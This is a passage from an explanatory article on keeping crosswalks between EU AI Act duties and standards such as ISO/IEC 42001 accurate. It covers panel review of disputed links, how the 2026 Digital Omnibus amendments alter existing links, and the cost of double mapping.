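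Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague, but experts can still drift toward the majority. If three panellists had given the scores in Marino's credit-scoring example (1, 5 and 5), the first might move to 5 only because the other two agreed with each other. The facilitator can reduce this risk by circulating the panellists' reasons before showing how many chose each score. Panels also take time, so a team could reserve them for disputed links.

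### When the law changes

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a good test of how to maintain a crosswalk because it affected links in different ways. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Change | Example | Effect on existing links |
|---|---|---|
| Moved provision | Article 10(5), on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, became Article 4a(1) | The reference is out of date, and mappers should compare the wording |
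| Weaker duty | Article 4 now requires measures to support staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any specific level | The relationship type may be wrong |
| New bans | Article 5 now covers AI that creates sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | The table needs new rows |
| Different scope | Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery | Tables for machinery makers need a new legal text on one side |
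| Later start dates | Articles 8 to 15 | Only the dates are out of date |
| No change in wording | Articles 8, 9 and 12 to 15 | The links still stand |

The moved provision is the easiest to find. Butt and colleagues kept Article 10(5) as a separate entry because they found nothing like it in ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF. That entry now refers to a deleted paragraph. Their software wouldn't detect this because it checks links against the team's own list of items, not the current law.

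The change to Article 4 is harder to spot because the article kept its number, so a company that checked only for broken references would miss it. The old version required companies to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. A mapper could have rated a general training programme as only partly sufficient, since some employees might finish it without learning enough. Under the new version, the same programme may be sufficient.

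The new bans can also make an old link incomplete. Suppose a crosswalk links Article 5 to a control that screens the intended purpose of each system. A company that sells an image generator for advertising could pass that screening and still break the new rule, because the rule also covers systems that foreseeably produce the banned images and lack reasonable safeguards. Screening for intended purpose used to be the right check, but it now covers only part of the article.

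The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that correspond to those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A mapper can't complete the new table until the Commission has written them. Until AI standards are available under the machinery law, manufacturers will be able to rely on those cited under the AI Act, so some of the work on the old table will remain useful.

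Even the unchanged articles need another check later. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already provide equivalent protection, and it may then limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for certain products. The Omnibus also changed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a product is high-risk. A link to Article 9 could be correct even though the article no longer applies to the company's product. Each crosswalk should therefore list the definitions and scope rules it depends on, so that a change to one of them prompts a review.

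The Omnibus also makes one official link easier to find. The AI Act now treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that law. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, but someone who read only the AI Act could have missed it. Mappers can record this link as sufficient under those conditions because the legislators have already made that judgment.

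NIST's rules for updating a mapping are a useful model. A change that could require users to modify what they have already done is major and goes through the full review again. Adding links without altering existing ones is minor and needs a 30-day comment period, while correcting a typing error needs no comment period. Reclassifying the link to Article 4 would probably be major, while adding rows for the new bans would be minor. "Minor" here describes the change to the table, not the importance of the bans to a compliance manager.

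### Is the extra work worth it?

Double mapping takes a lot of time. At the pace of the attorneys in Yang and colleagues' study, each mapper would need about 55 hours to compare Butt and colleagues' items from the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Three mappers would need about 164 hours in total, not counting training or adjudication. The attorneys worked fast, so careful mapping would probably take longer.

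Double-mapping a planning table would usually waste money, because someone will read the legal text later anyway. A company that plans to use a crosswalk in a compliance claim can double-map the duties the claim depends on, plus a random sample of the others. Comparing ten duties with all 55 ISO items would take a second mapper about 15 hours at the same pace. The random sample would roughly show how reliable the remaining rows are, but it wouldn't correct them.

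Tighter rules, such as matching provisions by title, can also make mappers agree on the wrong answer. More subtly, NIST's guidance advises mappers to choose the relationship and rationale that give the highest strength score. Mappers who all follow this advice may agree more often, but they will also lean toward the most generous reading. That may do little harm in a table that points readers to useful material, but it is a bad rule for deciding whether a clause satisfies a legal duty.

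Agreement scores can't reveal this problem, so the team needs an outside check. A lawyer who didn't write the codebook could look for rules that settle legal questions by assumption. For quality management duties, the team could check its links against the annex to EN 18286. It could also add a few links it knows are wrong and see whether reviewers reject them.

Some disagreement will survive all of this because no court or regulator has settled the law. Forcing the mappers to agree would make the table tidier but less accurate. The record below is an invented example of how to keep the dispute visible, using one of the close calls under Article 9:

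| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 9(2)(a): identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Provision | Impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Question | Is conforming to the provision always enough to meet the duty? |
| Original answers | Mapper A: yes. Mappers B and C: no |
| Reason for yes | An assessment of effects on people and society has to cover all three kinds of risk |
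| Reason for no | An organisation could conform without covering all three for this system |
| Status | Open legal question |
| What to do now | Assess all three kinds of risk directly |
| What could settle it | Commission guidance, a cited harmonised standard on risk management or a court ruling |
| Last checked | AI Act as amended in July 2026 |

With the "what to do now" row, the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. It can do the extra assessment and meet the duty under either reading. If that would be very expensive, it at least knows which legal question to ask a lawyer.

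Coverage also becomes a range when mappers disagree about links. If they disagreed about the single link and the two close calls in the strict table for Article 9, the table should show coverage of 0% to 30%, with the three disputed links listed beside it.
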